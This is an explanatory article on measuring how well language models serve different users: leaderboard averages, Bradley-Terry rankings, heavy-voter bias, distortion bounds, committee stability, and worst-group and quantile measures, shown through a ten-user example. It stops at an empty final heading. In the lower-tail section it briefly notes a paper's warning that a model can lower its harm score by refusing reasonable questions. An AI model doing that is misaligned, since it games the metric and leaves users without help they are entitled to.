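# Measuring how well language models serve different users: averages, worst-served groups, quantiles and inequality

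## What does an average score say about a model's users?

Large language models are the programs that write the replies in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People choosing between models often consult a leaderboard, a public table that ranks them by a single number. When that number comes from human judgements, it is nearly always an average, such as a mean rating or the share of comparisons a model wins. Because an average pools everyone who took part, a model that delights most people and fails a few can rank above one that serves everyone decently, and readers of the leaderboard can't tell. Several researchers have proposed also measuring how satisfaction varies across users, including how the worst-served group fares, what the bottom tenth of users get, and how unequal the results are. Whether these measures are worth the trouble depends first on what goes into the average.

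### How a model gets its score

The most direct method is to ask people for ratings. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants wrote their own messages (prompts) and saw up to four answers from different models. They rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on it. A model's mean rating is the average of all the scores its answers received.

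Choosing between two answers is easier than rating them, and much of the data behind model rankings consists of such choices. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and chooses one of four options: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A model's *win rate* is the share of its comparisons in which voters prefer its answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model one strength score and predicts the outcome of a comparison from the difference between the two models' scores.

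Human votes are slow to collect, so developers also train a separate program, a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a number, called a reward, and the mean reward over a set of prompts is a faster substitute for a round of voting. Developers use the same rewards to train language models. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) observe in *Personalized Benchmarking* that work of this kind generally treats human preferences as a single aggregate signal. An ordinary reward model is given the prompt and the answer but not who is asking, so it gives a terse answer the same reward whether the user likes terse answers or hates them. Differences between users are therefore lost before anyone computes a mean.

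### Ten users and three models

All these averages combine individual judgements, but describing users requires a number for each user. *User utility* here means a number for how well a model serves one user, such as that user's mean rating of its answers. A model's *utility distribution* is the distribution of user utilities across its whole user population.

In this invented example, ten users rated three models on a scale from 0 to 100. Each entry is one user's utility for one model.

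| User | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95 | 75 | 50 |
| 2 | 95 | 75 | 50 |
| 3 | 90 | 75 | 50 |
| 4 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| 5 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| 6 | 85 | 70 | 50 |
| 7 | 85 | 70 | 50 |
| 8 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| 9 | 20 | 65 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| **Mean** | **74** | **69.5** | **50** |

Model A has the highest mean. If every user casts one vote for whichever of A and B gives them higher utility, A also wins 80% of the votes. A leaderboard based on either number would put A first.

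Users 9 and 10 belong to a minority group. Their mean utility is 15 under model A and 62.5 under model B, while the other eight users average 88.75 under A and 71.25 under B. A's overall lead of 4.5 points is the net result of eight users doing better with A by 15 to 20 points each, 140 in total, and two doing worse by 45 and 50. No user's utility under A is close to its mean of 74. The nearest is 80, and the highest below the mean is 20.

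Model C gives all ten users the same mediocre service, with a score of 50 each. A model that scored 100 for five users and 0 for the other five would have the same mean.

### Heavy users count for more

The means in the table give each person equal weight. Leaderboards mostly average over votes, and some people vote far more than others. Suppose user *i* gives a model *nᵢ* ratings, with mean *uᵢ*. Pooling all the ratings of *N* users gives

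mean over ratings = (n₁u₁ + … + n_N u_N) / (n₁ + … + n_N) = mean over users + Cov(n, u) / mean(n)

where Cov(n, u) is the covariance between how much people rate and how satisfied they are. If activity has nothing to do with satisfaction, the covariance is zero and the two means agree. If the heavy users are the happy ones, pooling flatters the model.

Small changes in how often each user rates can change the result, even if no user's opinion changes. If users 1 and 2 rate each model ten times and everyone else rates each once, model A's pooled mean rises from 74 to 87.5 and B's from 69.5 to 73, so A's lead grows from 4.5 points to more than 14. If users 9 and 10 instead rate each model twice and everyone else once, A falls to 64.2 and B to 68.3, which puts B first. A still takes two thirds of the votes against B, so the two kinds of average now pick different models.

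Arena invites visitors to vote as many times as they like. The short example that comes with the site's open-source ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, loads columns for the first model, the second model and the winner, but none for the voter. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), describes a reweighting that keeps scores unbiased however often the site draws each model, but it mentions no similar correction for how often each person votes.

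Voting on the site is very uneven. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the platform, reports around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Chen and colleagues analysed a later log with about 1.8 million votes from 491,867 voter identifiers. On the pairs of unchanging models they studied, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, or roughly 60 votes each, compared with two or three for everyone else. The identifiers derive from network addresses, so an office may count as one voter and a person with a phone and a laptop as two. The true concentration per person could therefore be higher or lower.

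Concentrated voting does harm only if heavy voters judge differently from light ones, and some evidence suggests they do. Chen and colleagues found that, within the same calendar month, votes cast after at least ten earlier ones from the same identifier were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad", compared with an average of about 17%. If heavy voters are harsher on every model, satisfaction with all of them falls, but their ranking need not change. The ranking could change only if heavy voters preferred different models from light voters, which this figure doesn't measure.

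Software companies face the same problem when they test changes to their apps. *How to Measure Your App* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of measuring Snapchat's speed in 152 experiments. An event-level metric pools all loading times, while a user-level metric summarises each user's loading times, then averages across users. In one experiment, the event-level metric showed a clear effect (p = 0.007), but the user-level metric did not (p = 0.43). Only people with expensive phones had benefited. They were a minority of users but opened the app most often.

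Across all 8,338 metric results, the two methods disagreed about 10% of the time on whether an effect was significant or on its direction. Much of that disagreement may be noise, because about 5.8% of event-level results and 6.3% of user-level results were significant, and a 5% threshold would produce nearly that many by chance. Only 13 results were significant in opposite directions. The single experiment is stronger evidence because the mechanism is visible.

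Averaging over users corrects the weighting only among users in the sample. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) shows, for a simple model of user behaviour, that light users are less likely to appear in any given test period. A sample collected over a few weeks therefore contains too many heavy users, even if each counts once. A study that recruits its participants can avoid much of this bias. Kirk and colleagues, for example, asked each participant for six conversations, so no heavy user could dominate the data.

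Xie and colleagues recommend computing both kinds of metric, which seems right for a company that also has to keep most of its traffic running well. The mean over users is the relevant metric for the narrower question of how well a model serves its users, and model A still ranks first by that metric in the ten-user example.

### The case against relying on the mean

The most developed argument for looking beyond the mean comes from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, songs or products. In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) first acknowledge why the mean is so popular. It can be used to rank any set of systems and pick a winner, which makes it easy to decide what to deploy. It also describes the centre of the data, and in large samples its random error follows a bell curve, which makes significance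 tests easy.

According to Ekstrand and colleagues, averaging relies on assumptions that usually go unstated. The standard procedure scores a system on each request with one formula, which assumes one way of using the results, and then averages the scores. This treats users as interchangeable and lets one user's gain cancel another's loss. In the table above, the 140 points that the other users gain under model A outweigh the 95 points that users 9 and 10 lose. The mean would be the same even if every other system also served those two users badly. Ekstrand and colleagues add that almost any change to a system helps some users and hurts others, so a better mean does not show that any particular person is better off.

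They want evaluators to report three classes of distribution. *Sample distributions* show how uncertain a point estimate is. Model A's mean of 74 would have been somewhat different with ten other users, or with the same ten on another day. *Subgroup distributions* break the result down by kind of user, and here they would show a score of 15 for one group and 88.75 for the other. *Stakeholder distributions* cover people affected by the system other than its users, such as the musicians whose songs a recommender could suggest.

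They point out that two systems with the same mean can give people very different experiences, and they use search systems from TREC, a long-running series of public tests, to show how much a difference in means leaves out. The systems are scored on average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top. In one pair of systems, the means differ by 0.003. This difference is statistically significant, but on individual queries it stays between −0.04 and 0.03, and users would be unlikely to notice it. In another pair, the means differ by 0.06, which is not statistically significant, but the differences on individual queries range from −0.6 to 0.4. Someone who relied on means and significance tests would focus on the first pair and dismiss the second, where the choice of system matters a great deal to the user.

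Their case study, which concerns users instead of queries, compared an existing film recommender with a proposed replacement on 1,500 test users. The replacement had a slightly higher mean score (0.061 against 0.057, p = 0.07), but about 30% of users got worse recommendations from it. Most of the improvement went to women, whom the old system had served less well than men. When the experiment was repeated 50 times with different random splits of the data, the overall improvement appeared in some runs but not others, while the narrowing of the gap between women and men persisted. The study is meant to demonstrate a method and uses default settings throughout, so it isn't evidence of how often real replacements hurt 30% of users. It does show that the breakdown by users can be more stable than the overall result, which is surprising because subgroups are smaller than the whole.

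### What carries over to language models

The same arithmetic applies to language models, and so does the concern about subgroups. Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than panels of 100 representative participants, but non-white people were worse off under the white panels' choices. An evaluator who saw only the population average would have preferred the white panels.

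User utilities are much harder to measure for language models than for film recommenders. In the film study, the researchers hid five of each user's past ratings and checked whether the system recommended those films, so they could score any number of systems without asking the user anything. When a person asks a language model for a wedding speech, there is no right answer to check against. Someone has to judge the speech, ideally the person who wanted it, and few people have the patience to judge dozens of versions. Real tables of user utilities are therefore incomplete, unlike the ten-user table. The average participant in the study by Kirk and colleagues rated 14 of the 21 models, and an Arena visitor who votes twice has seen four models at most. In the Arena data that Gârbacea and colleagues used, only 115 of 13,383 users had cast at least 25 votes.

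The judgements also measure how pleased people were with an answer, which is a looser standard than relevance. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,143 votes on mathematical problems with a definite answer, using two other language models to check the responses. Where one response was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one 74% of the time. Where both were right, voters still declared a winner in 56% of cases, which suggests that they were choosing on style. A utility built from such votes therefore includes some people's satisfaction with wrong answers.

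Unlike a film recommender, a language model does many different jobs for the same user, such as fixing code and drafting a letter to a landlord. How well models compare depends on the task. In the Arena votes that Jung and colleagues studied, no Claude model ranked in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. About 30% of all prompts concerned programming and AI development, so the pooled ranking leans towards what programmers want even if each programmer votes only once.

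For the same reason, a difference between two users' utilities may reflect different requests rather than different tastes. A user's utility is itself an average. User 8's utility of 80 for model A could come from ten answers each worth 80, or from eight programming answers at 95 and two letters at 20. In the second case, user 8 has the same complaint about the letters as user 9 has about everything, but a table with one number per user doesn't show it.

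## How can a high win rate hide badly served users?

In the ten-user example, model A wins 80% of the votes against model B because eight users prefer it. Its win rate would be 80% whether the other two found A slightly worse than B or completely useless. A ranking built from votes leaves out how strongly each user prefers one model to another, which users disagree with the majority, and whether any of the models is good enough for them.

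### One score per model

In the Bradley-Terry model that Arena uses, if θ(x) and θ(y) are the scores of language models x and y, the predicted probability that a voter prefers x's answer is

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(x) − θ(y))))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1.39 gives the higher-scored model an 80% chance, and a gap of 2.94 gives it a 95% chance. The site chooses the scores that make the votes it received most probable.

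The formula doesn't account for who cast each vote. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, call this the main conceptual flaw of Arena's approach, because it treats every vote as coming from one generic person. If x beats y 80% of the time, the formula describes every voter as picking y one time in five, even if a fifth of users would pick y every time.

The ten-user table doesn't fit the formula. Suppose each user votes once on each pair of models, always for the one with the higher utility. No set of three scores can reproduce the results. B always beats C, so B's score must be far above C's. A beats B, so A's score must be higher still, and A should then beat C almost every time. In fact A loses to C among users 9 and 10. The best-fitting scores are a compromise that gets every pair wrong:

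| Pair | Actual share of votes | Bradley-Terry prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 80% | 67% |
| B over C | 100% | 87% |
| A over C | 80% | 93% |

More votes would not help, because a single Bradley-Terry model can't represent a mixture of people who each follow their own Bradley-Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this.

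If the site draws opponents at random, a Bradley-Terry leaderboard ranks models by their Borda score, which is the share of all its comparisons that a model wins. In the example, A wins 16 of its 20 votes, B wins 12 and C wins 2, so A comes first. The leaderboard can therefore hide badly served users in the same way that a win rate can.

### How strongly users prefer a model

Suppose A's developer raises the utilities of users 9 and 10 from 20 and 10 to 60 and 55. Both users still prefer B, which gives them 65 and 60. Now suppose a new model, D, scores one point above B for users 1 to 8 and zero for users 9 and 10.

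| Model | Utility for users 9 and 10 | Mean utility | Votes won against B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 and 10 | 74 | 80% |
| A, improved | 60 and 55 | 82.5 | 80% |
| D | 0 and 0 | 57.8 | 80% |

On a leaderboard with only B, C and D, model D would come first because it also beats C by 80% to 20%. But B's mean is 69.5, nearly twelve points higher than D's, and B is not useless to any user.

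A's improvement would show up against C, which gives everyone 50. The improved A beats C for all ten users, while the old A lost to C for two of them. So improving a model for a minority of users raises its win rate only if some competitor's quality for those users falls between the model's old and new quality.

Real voters are less consistent than this. Someone who barely prefers one answer will often pick the other, so narrow preferences produce nearly even votes and strong ones produce lopsided votes. Win rates then do contain some information about strength. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much. They give each user a separate set of utilities between 0 and 1, and assume that a user with utilities u(x) and u(y) picks x with probability

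1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to one person at a time. β controls how closely votes follow utilities. At β = 0 people vote at random, and when β is very large they almost always pick the answer they prefer. For example, Gölz and colleagues consider a user who would choose the worst possible answer over the best in 1% of comparisons between the two, which makes β about 4.6.

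With that β, and the ten-user table rescaled to run from 0 to 1, A wins 57% of votes against B, the improved A wins 64%, and D wins only 42%. D now loses to B, which has the higher mean, so noise in the votes improves the ranking here.

Even when users with stronger preferences are more likely to vote for the model that serves them better, strong preferences still count for too little if the aim is to find the model with the highest mean utility, because the probability curve flattens as preferences grow stronger. A user whose utilities for two models differ by 0.2 picks the better one about 71% of the time, 21 points above an even split. A difference of 1 is five times as large but raises that rate to only about 99%, or 49 points above an even split.

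### How much average utility the votes can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage as *distortion*. They divide the highest mean utility that any option offers by the mean utility that a voting method achieves, assume unlimited votes, and take the population of users for which this ratio is worst. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best option. They prove that if each user votes once and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

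(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 2.34 when β is 4.6, and approaches β/2 as β grows. So even the best possible method, given infinitely many votes, may achieve less than half the mean utility available.

The proof constructs a population in which every pair of models ties. A small minority gets utility 1 from one special model and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special model and a small utility, say 0.01, from each of the others. At β = 4.6, the special model ties with each of the others when the minority makes up 2.3% of users. The minority votes for the special model 99% of the time, while the other 97.7% of users vote against it only 51.1% of the time because they see little difference in utility. The special model's mean utility is 0.023 and that of every other model is 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34. But all the win rates are exactly 50%, so the votes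 don't show which model is special.

This population is unusual because almost nobody gets anything of value from any model. Choosing the special model would also leave 97.7% of users with nothing. The theorem is about the mean, so a method with low distortion can still serve some users terribly. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this in their closing discussion, calling high average utility necessary but not sufficient and leaving fairness as an open question.

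The Bradley-Terry ranking has a worse guarantee than *maximal lotteries*, which achieves the best possible bound by picking a probability mix of options that no other mix beats on expected votes. Bradley-Terry's distortion is at least roughly β when β is large, and at most the square of the expression above (about 5.5 at β = 4.6). Gölz and colleagues apply this to Chatbot Arena, where the top-ranked model could in principle be about β times less useful to the average user than another model on the list.

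They also show that if a site chooses its pairs in certain correlated ways, the loss from Bradley-Terry has no upper limit. This worries them because Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. However, they fit the scores without weights. As Haghtalab and colleagues describe it, Arena's method weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair, which should remove much of the effect.

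The same result matters in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, where developers use a reward model to train a language model while keeping it close to its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that this restriction can make the loss grow exponentially with β. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply that also has Haghtalab as an author, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people voted on and the answers the original model tends to give. They find that without this mismatch, a version of the method that caps rewards has a distortion proportional to β, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

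All these bounds describe worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured losses using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one vote per person from some of the ratings and used others to check the outcome. When a method equivalent to maximal lotteries chose one mix for everybody, the distortion in the worst-affected group averaged 1.28, so that group could have had 28% more utility from the mix that suited it best. Their own method, which uses each person's group memberships and can serve different people different mixes, reduced this to 1.08. The ratings were real, but a choice among four coffees is very different from a leaderboard of language models.

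A loss of average utility also does not always hurt the worst-served users. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries each have a mean utility of 1.33, and medium ones have a mean of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, medium summaries still win 50.3% of votes against either alternative, so they rank first. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but all three types get some value from a medium summary, while two of the three get none from a short or long one.

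A high win rate is generally weak evidence about either the mean or the bottom of the utility distribution. Shirali and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous votes can't reliably rank options by mean utility. They improve the estimate by using pairs of votes known to come from the same person.

### Which users disagree

Linking votes to people matters for another reason, which has nothing to do with how strongly anyone feels. Haghtalab and colleagues compare two populations choosing among six models, *a* to *f*:

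| Population | Share of users | Order of preference, best first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 60% | a b c d e f |
| One | 40% | f e d c b a |
| Two | 10% each | a b c f d e; c b d f e a; c d a f b e; a e b f d c; b e d f a c |
| Two | 10% each | a d e f c b; a d e f b c; b c e f a d; b c e f d a; a c d f e b |

In both populations, 60% of users prefer the model with the earlier letter in each of the fifteen pairs (*a* over *b*, *a* over *c*, and so on). A Bradley-Terry leaderboard built from either population would rank the models in alphabetical order.

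Suppose people try the top three models on the leaderboard and keep the one they like best. In population two, everyone finds their favourite, because it is *a*, *b* or *c*. In population one, the top three are the models that 40% of users like least. Those users' favourite, *f*, is at the bottom of the leaderboard. It is also at the bottom in population two, where it is everyone's fourth choice.

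Two votes per person, one comparing *f* with *a* and one comparing *f* with *b*, would be enough to tell the populations apart. In population one, everybody who prefers *f* to *a* also prefers *f* to *b*. In population two, 40% prefer *f* to *a* and a different 40% prefer *f* to *b*, so nobody prefers *f* to both. A table of win rates pools the votes, so it doesn't show whether the same people preferred *f* each time.

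Error bars don't recover the missing information. Beside each model's rank, Arena now publishes a "rank spread", the range of positions the model could hold given the uncertainty in the scores. More votes would narrow that range in both populations, but 40% of population one would still dislike the top three models.

### Local stability

To protect groups like this, Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a condition from the theory of electing committees. They treat the top *k* models on a leaderboard as a committee with *k* seats. The committee is *locally stable* if no model outside it is preferred to all *k* members by more than 1/*k* of users. The idea is that a group of users large enough to fill one of the *k* seats shouldn't all prefer the same excluded model to every model on the committee. A ranking is stable if its top *k* models are locally stable for every *k*.

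In population one, the alphabetical ranking fails from *k* = 3 onwards. At *k* = 3, 40% of users prefer *f* to all of *a*, *b* and *c*, which exceeds the limit of 33%. At *k* = 5, the limit falls to 20%, which the same 40% still exceeds. Moving *f* to second place fixes the ranking at every *k*, because everyone's favourite is then in the top two. The alphabetical ranking needs no change for population two.

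The condition gives badly served users only limited protection. It places no restriction on the top-ranked model, because at *k* = 1 the permitted share is 100%. It protects a 5% minority only in lists of more than 20 models. In the ten-user example, the ranking A, B, C is stable because users 9 and 10 can find B in second place, but this doesn't help them if their employer buys the top-ranked model. The condition also depends only on the order of each user's preferences, so it can't distinguish a slightly worse model from a much worse one.

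A stable committee doesn't always exist. *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* (2019) gives an example with cyclic preferences in which every committee of three fails. The same work shows how to get round this with a *stable lottery*, a random draw among committees for which the condition holds on average over the draws. *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019) then showed how to turn such a lottery into one fixed committee that comes close to stability. Haghtalab and colleagues adapted that procedure so that it needs only pairwise votes from a sample of users:

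1. Reserve about half of the *k* places for the first round, a quarter for the second, and so on.
2. Find an approximately stable lottery over committees of the size reserved for this round, using only users whom no earlier round has satisfied.
3. For each committee in the lottery, ask a sample of these users to compare their favourite model in it with their favourite in other committees drawn from the lottery. Count a user as satisfied if the committee does at least as well as about a quarter of the draws.
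4. Add the models from the committee that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied.
5. Remove the satisfied users and repeat until the places are full.

Step 4 always makes progress because, for any one user, a randomly drawn committee is among that user's worst quarter of draws at most a quarter of the time. At least one committee must therefore leave at most about a quarter of the remaining users unsatisfied. Each round cuts the unsatisfied share by a factor of four but only halves the number of places, so later rounds have more places per remaining user.

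The guarantee comes from adding up a bound for each round. If a satisfied user prefers some outside model to the chosen committee, that user also prefers it to at least a quarter of the committees in the lottery. Because the lottery is stable, the share of such users in a round is at most 4 divided by the number of places in that round. The first round has *k*/2 places and includes everyone, so it contributes at most 8/*k*. The second has *k*/4 places and includes at most a quarter of users, so it contributes at most 4/*k*. The bounds keep halving, with 2/*k* for the third round, so their total approaches 16/*k*. Allowing for sampling error raises the 16 to about 19 at the smallest error setting that Haghtalab and colleagues work out.

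The theorem ensures that no more than about 16/*k* of users prefer any one excluded model to every model on a list of *k*, whereas true stability would require 1/*k*. For a list of 16 models or fewer, 16/*k* is at least 100%, so the guarantee is empty. The guarantee is weaker for a full ranking, which is built by choosing committees of 1, 2, 4, 8 models and so on and joining them end to end. This raises the factor from 16 to 64, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the top 64 places, and most people won't read further than that.

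### What the simulations found

The method did much better in simulations than the theorem guarantees. Haghtalab and colleagues first simulated populations made up of several clusters of users. Within each cluster, users' rankings of 20 models varied around a central ranking, by an amount set by a dispersion parameter φ. At φ = 0.1 a typical user disagrees with the central ranking on about 2 of the 190 pairs of models, at 0.5 on about 17, and at 0.9 on about 71, compared with 95 for someone who ranks at random. The committee method produced stable committees throughout. The top *k* models in a Bradley-Terry ranking were unstable as a committee for many values of *k* when φ was 0.1 or 0.5.

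Haghtalab and colleagues then based the clusters on real votes. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories from about 140,000 conversations, which were collected between April and July 2025 and released with LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Each category became a cluster, centred on the Bradley-Terry ranking for its votes and weighted by its share of comparisons.

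The overall Bradley-Terry ranking was unstable at *k* = 4 and *k* = 5 when φ was 0.1, and at *k* = 5 when φ was 0.5. Instability at *k* = 5 means that more than a fifth of the simulated users preferred the same excluded model to all of the top five. At φ = 0.9 the ranking was stable, because users' preferences were too scattered for any large group to agree on an alternative. Both new ranking methods were stable at every *k* and φ.

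The result at φ = 0.5 is more convincing than the one at φ = 0.1, where everyone in a category holds almost the same opinion of 20 models. Real people are unlikely to agree that closely. Haghtalab and colleagues tried several values of φ but did not estimate it from the votes, so we can't tell from the experiment how often real leaderboards fail the test.

The simulated users also represent categories of prompts. A real person who writes both code and birthday poems would belong to two clusters. The experiment therefore shows that, under some assumptions about how much people agree within a task, different tasks favour different models strongly enough to change the overall ranking. It provides no direct evidence that different people doing the same task want different models.

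Haghtalab and colleagues had to simulate because their method chooses which models to show each person based on earlier answers, and a fixed set of past votes doesn't allow that. Running it on a live site would require many comparisons from each visitor. The number per person grows at least in proportion to *k*, but the average visitor in Chatbot Arena's early data voted fewer than three times.

### When every model is bad

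Local stability would not help a group that every model serves badly, because the group has no better model to ask for. Pairwise votes can't even reveal that such a group exists. If we divide users 9 and 10's utilities in the original ten-user table by ten, A gives them 2 and 1, B gives them 6.5 and 6, and C gives them 5 each. They still rank the models in the same order, so their votes don't change if they always vote for the model they prefer. The leaderboard ranking then stays the same, even though B's mean falls from 69.5 to 58.25 and these two users no longer have any model worth using.

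Bradley-Terry scores have the same limitation. They measure how models compare with one another, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predicted win rates. A slide presentation for *Chatbot Arena* calls human satisfaction the ultimate metric but reports its results as Bradley-Terry scores.

The sites do collect one piece of absolute information, the "both are bad" votes on Arena and their equivalent on a rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. Code for an older Elo rating (the system used in chess), quoted in the online discussion *Human level representation?*, gives each model half a win for such a vote, as for an ordinary tie. Someone who found both answers useless therefore affected the ratings in the same way as someone who found both excellent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaged version of the 2025 votes, codes "both bad" as zero,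 the same as a loss, which at least separates it from a tie. Neither coding shows whether the rejections are spread across all users or come mostly from the same few people, though anyone with the votes and the voter identifiers could count them by user.

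## What do worst-case and quantile measures reward?

A reader can see from a table of ten users that model A fails two of them. With ten thousand users, an evaluator needs a summary number that falls when a model serves some of them badly. Researchers use several such numbers, and an improvement that raises one may not raise another.

Most of the calculations start by sorting a model's *N* user utilities from lowest to highest, so that u₍₁₎ is the lowest, u₍₂₎ the second lowest, and so on. For the worst-group score below, users 1 to 8 form one group and users 9 and 10 form the other.

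| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | (u₍₁₎ + u₍₂₎ + … ) / N | 74 | 69.5 | 50 |
| Median | midpoint of u₍₅₎ and u₍₆₎, for ten users | 87.5 | 70 | 50 |
| Minimum | u₍₁₎ | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Worst-group score | the lowest of the groups' mean utilities | 15 | 62.5 | 50 |
| Lower-tail mean, worst 20% | (u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₖ₎) / k, where k is 20% of N | 15 | 62.5 | 50 |
| Share below a floor of 40 | number of users with utility under 40, divided by N | 20% | 0% | 0% |

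Another rule, *leximin*, ranks models without scoring them. It compares two models by their lowest utilities, then by their second lowest if those are equal, and so on until they differ. Here the lowest utilities are 60 for B, 50 for C and 10 for A, so the first comparison is enough to rank them in that order.

The mean and the median rank A first. The minimum, the worst-group score, the lower-tail mean and leximin all rank B first and A last. The share below the floor also ranks A last, but it gives B and C the same score.

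### Which improvements change the result

Suppose A's developer has time for only one of four improvements.

| Measure | A now | User 10 from 10 to 18 | User 9 from 20 to 60 | Users 6 and 7 from 85 to 90 | User 1 from 95 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 74 | 74.8 | 78 | 75 | 74.5 |
| Median | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 90 | 87.5 |
| Minimum | 10 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Worst-group score | 15 | 19 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
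| Lower-tail mean, worst 20% | 15 | 19 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Share below 40 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Leximin, compared with A now | | better | better | better | better |

The minimum rises with user 10's utility until user 10 overtakes user 9, and improving anyone else's utility doesn't change it. A developer judged on the minimum would therefore choose 8 points for user 10 over 40 points for user 9.

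The median depends on the users in the middle. A's median would stay at 87.5 if the scores of users 9 and 10 both rose to 85 or both fell to zero. This makes the median a worse guide to badly served users than the mean, which at least changes when their scores do.

A lower quantile, such as the 10th percentile, reflects worse-served users than the median does, but the choice of quantile can reverse the ranking. With the same midpoint rule as the median, the 10th percentile is 15 for A and 62.5 for B, while the 30th percentile is 82.5 for A and 67.5 for B. A's 20th percentile is 50, the midpoint between users at 20 and 80, although no user has a utility near 50 under A. Quantiles also don't depend on how far below them people fall. A's 30th percentile would still be 82.5 if users 9 and 10 got nothing.

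The lower-tail mean uses everyone below the cut, so it rises when either user 9 or user 10 gains. It is also less sensitive to where the cut falls. B has the higher lower-tail mean for every share up to the worst 70% of users (67.1 for B against 65.7 for A at 70%), and A overtakes B only at 80%. Gains above the cut don't affect the lower-tail mean, and gains and losses inside the tail can cancel. If users 9 and 10 had utilities of 40 and 0 instead of 20 and 10, A's lower-tail mean would rise from 15 to 20 even though its worst-served user's utility would fall from 10 to 0.

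In this example the worst-group score equals the lower-tail mean because the two worst-served users make up the minority group. If user 8's utility dropped from 80 to 0, the lower-tail mean would fall to 5, but the worst-group score would stay at 15 because the majority's mean would be 78.75. The worst-group score also depends on choosing the right groups. If the ten users were split into odd and even numbers, the worst-group score would be 72 for A and 68 for B, which would put A first. The lower-tail mean for the worst 20% doesn't require anyone to name groups, and it is a lower limit on the mean of every group containing at least 20% of users. However, it doesn't show a developer who the worst-served users are.

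The share of users below a floor changes only when someone crosses the floor. User 9's move from 20 to 60 halves it, while user 10's move from 10 to 18 leaves it unchanged. A user who goes from 39 to 41 counts as much as one who goes from 0 to 100, and a user already below the floor can drop to 0 without changing the share. The choice of floor can also decide the ranking. With a floor of 68, A ranks first because 20% of users fall below the floor under A, compared with 30% under B. The measure makes most sense when the floor marks a meaningful threshold, such as the point at which an answer is good enough to use.

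Leximin registers all four improvements, but it can also rank a model higher for a tiny gain at the bottom despite enormous losses elsewhere. A model that gave every user a utility of 11 would beat A on both leximin and the minimum, because A's lowest utility is 10, even though the mean would drop from 74 to 11. Giving everyone 16 would be enough to beat A on the lower-tail mean and the worst-group score, and giving everyone 40 would be enough to beat it on the share below 40.

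Some researchers already use lower-tail means to evaluate language models, though they average over prompts instead of users. *SHARP* (2026) measures social harms such as bias in models' answers, and its main statistic is the average risk score over the most harmful 5% of cases. It reports that the mean understates this extreme behaviour, but the mean over all cases can never be worse than the mean over the worst ones. The more useful finding is that models differed widely in the tail. It also warns that a model may achieve a low risk score by refusing to answer, which wouldn't help a user with a reasonable question.

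*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) divides the mean of the worst 25% of results by the overall mean. This ratio showed weak spots that win rates did not, since the main training methods it compared all had high win rates in every category of harm. For one method without any adjustment for risk, the ratio ranged from 0.06 to 0.66 across ten categories on a random set of prompts, while methods with the adjustment reached 0.60 or more in most categories.

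Such a ratio doesn't measure how good the worst results are. In the ten-user example, the ratio for the worst 20% is 0.20 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C. C ranks first because it serves everyone equally, even though that service is mediocre. Both papers also average over prompts, so a poor tail could mean that every user occasionally has a bad experience or that a few users always do.

### Three tests for a measure

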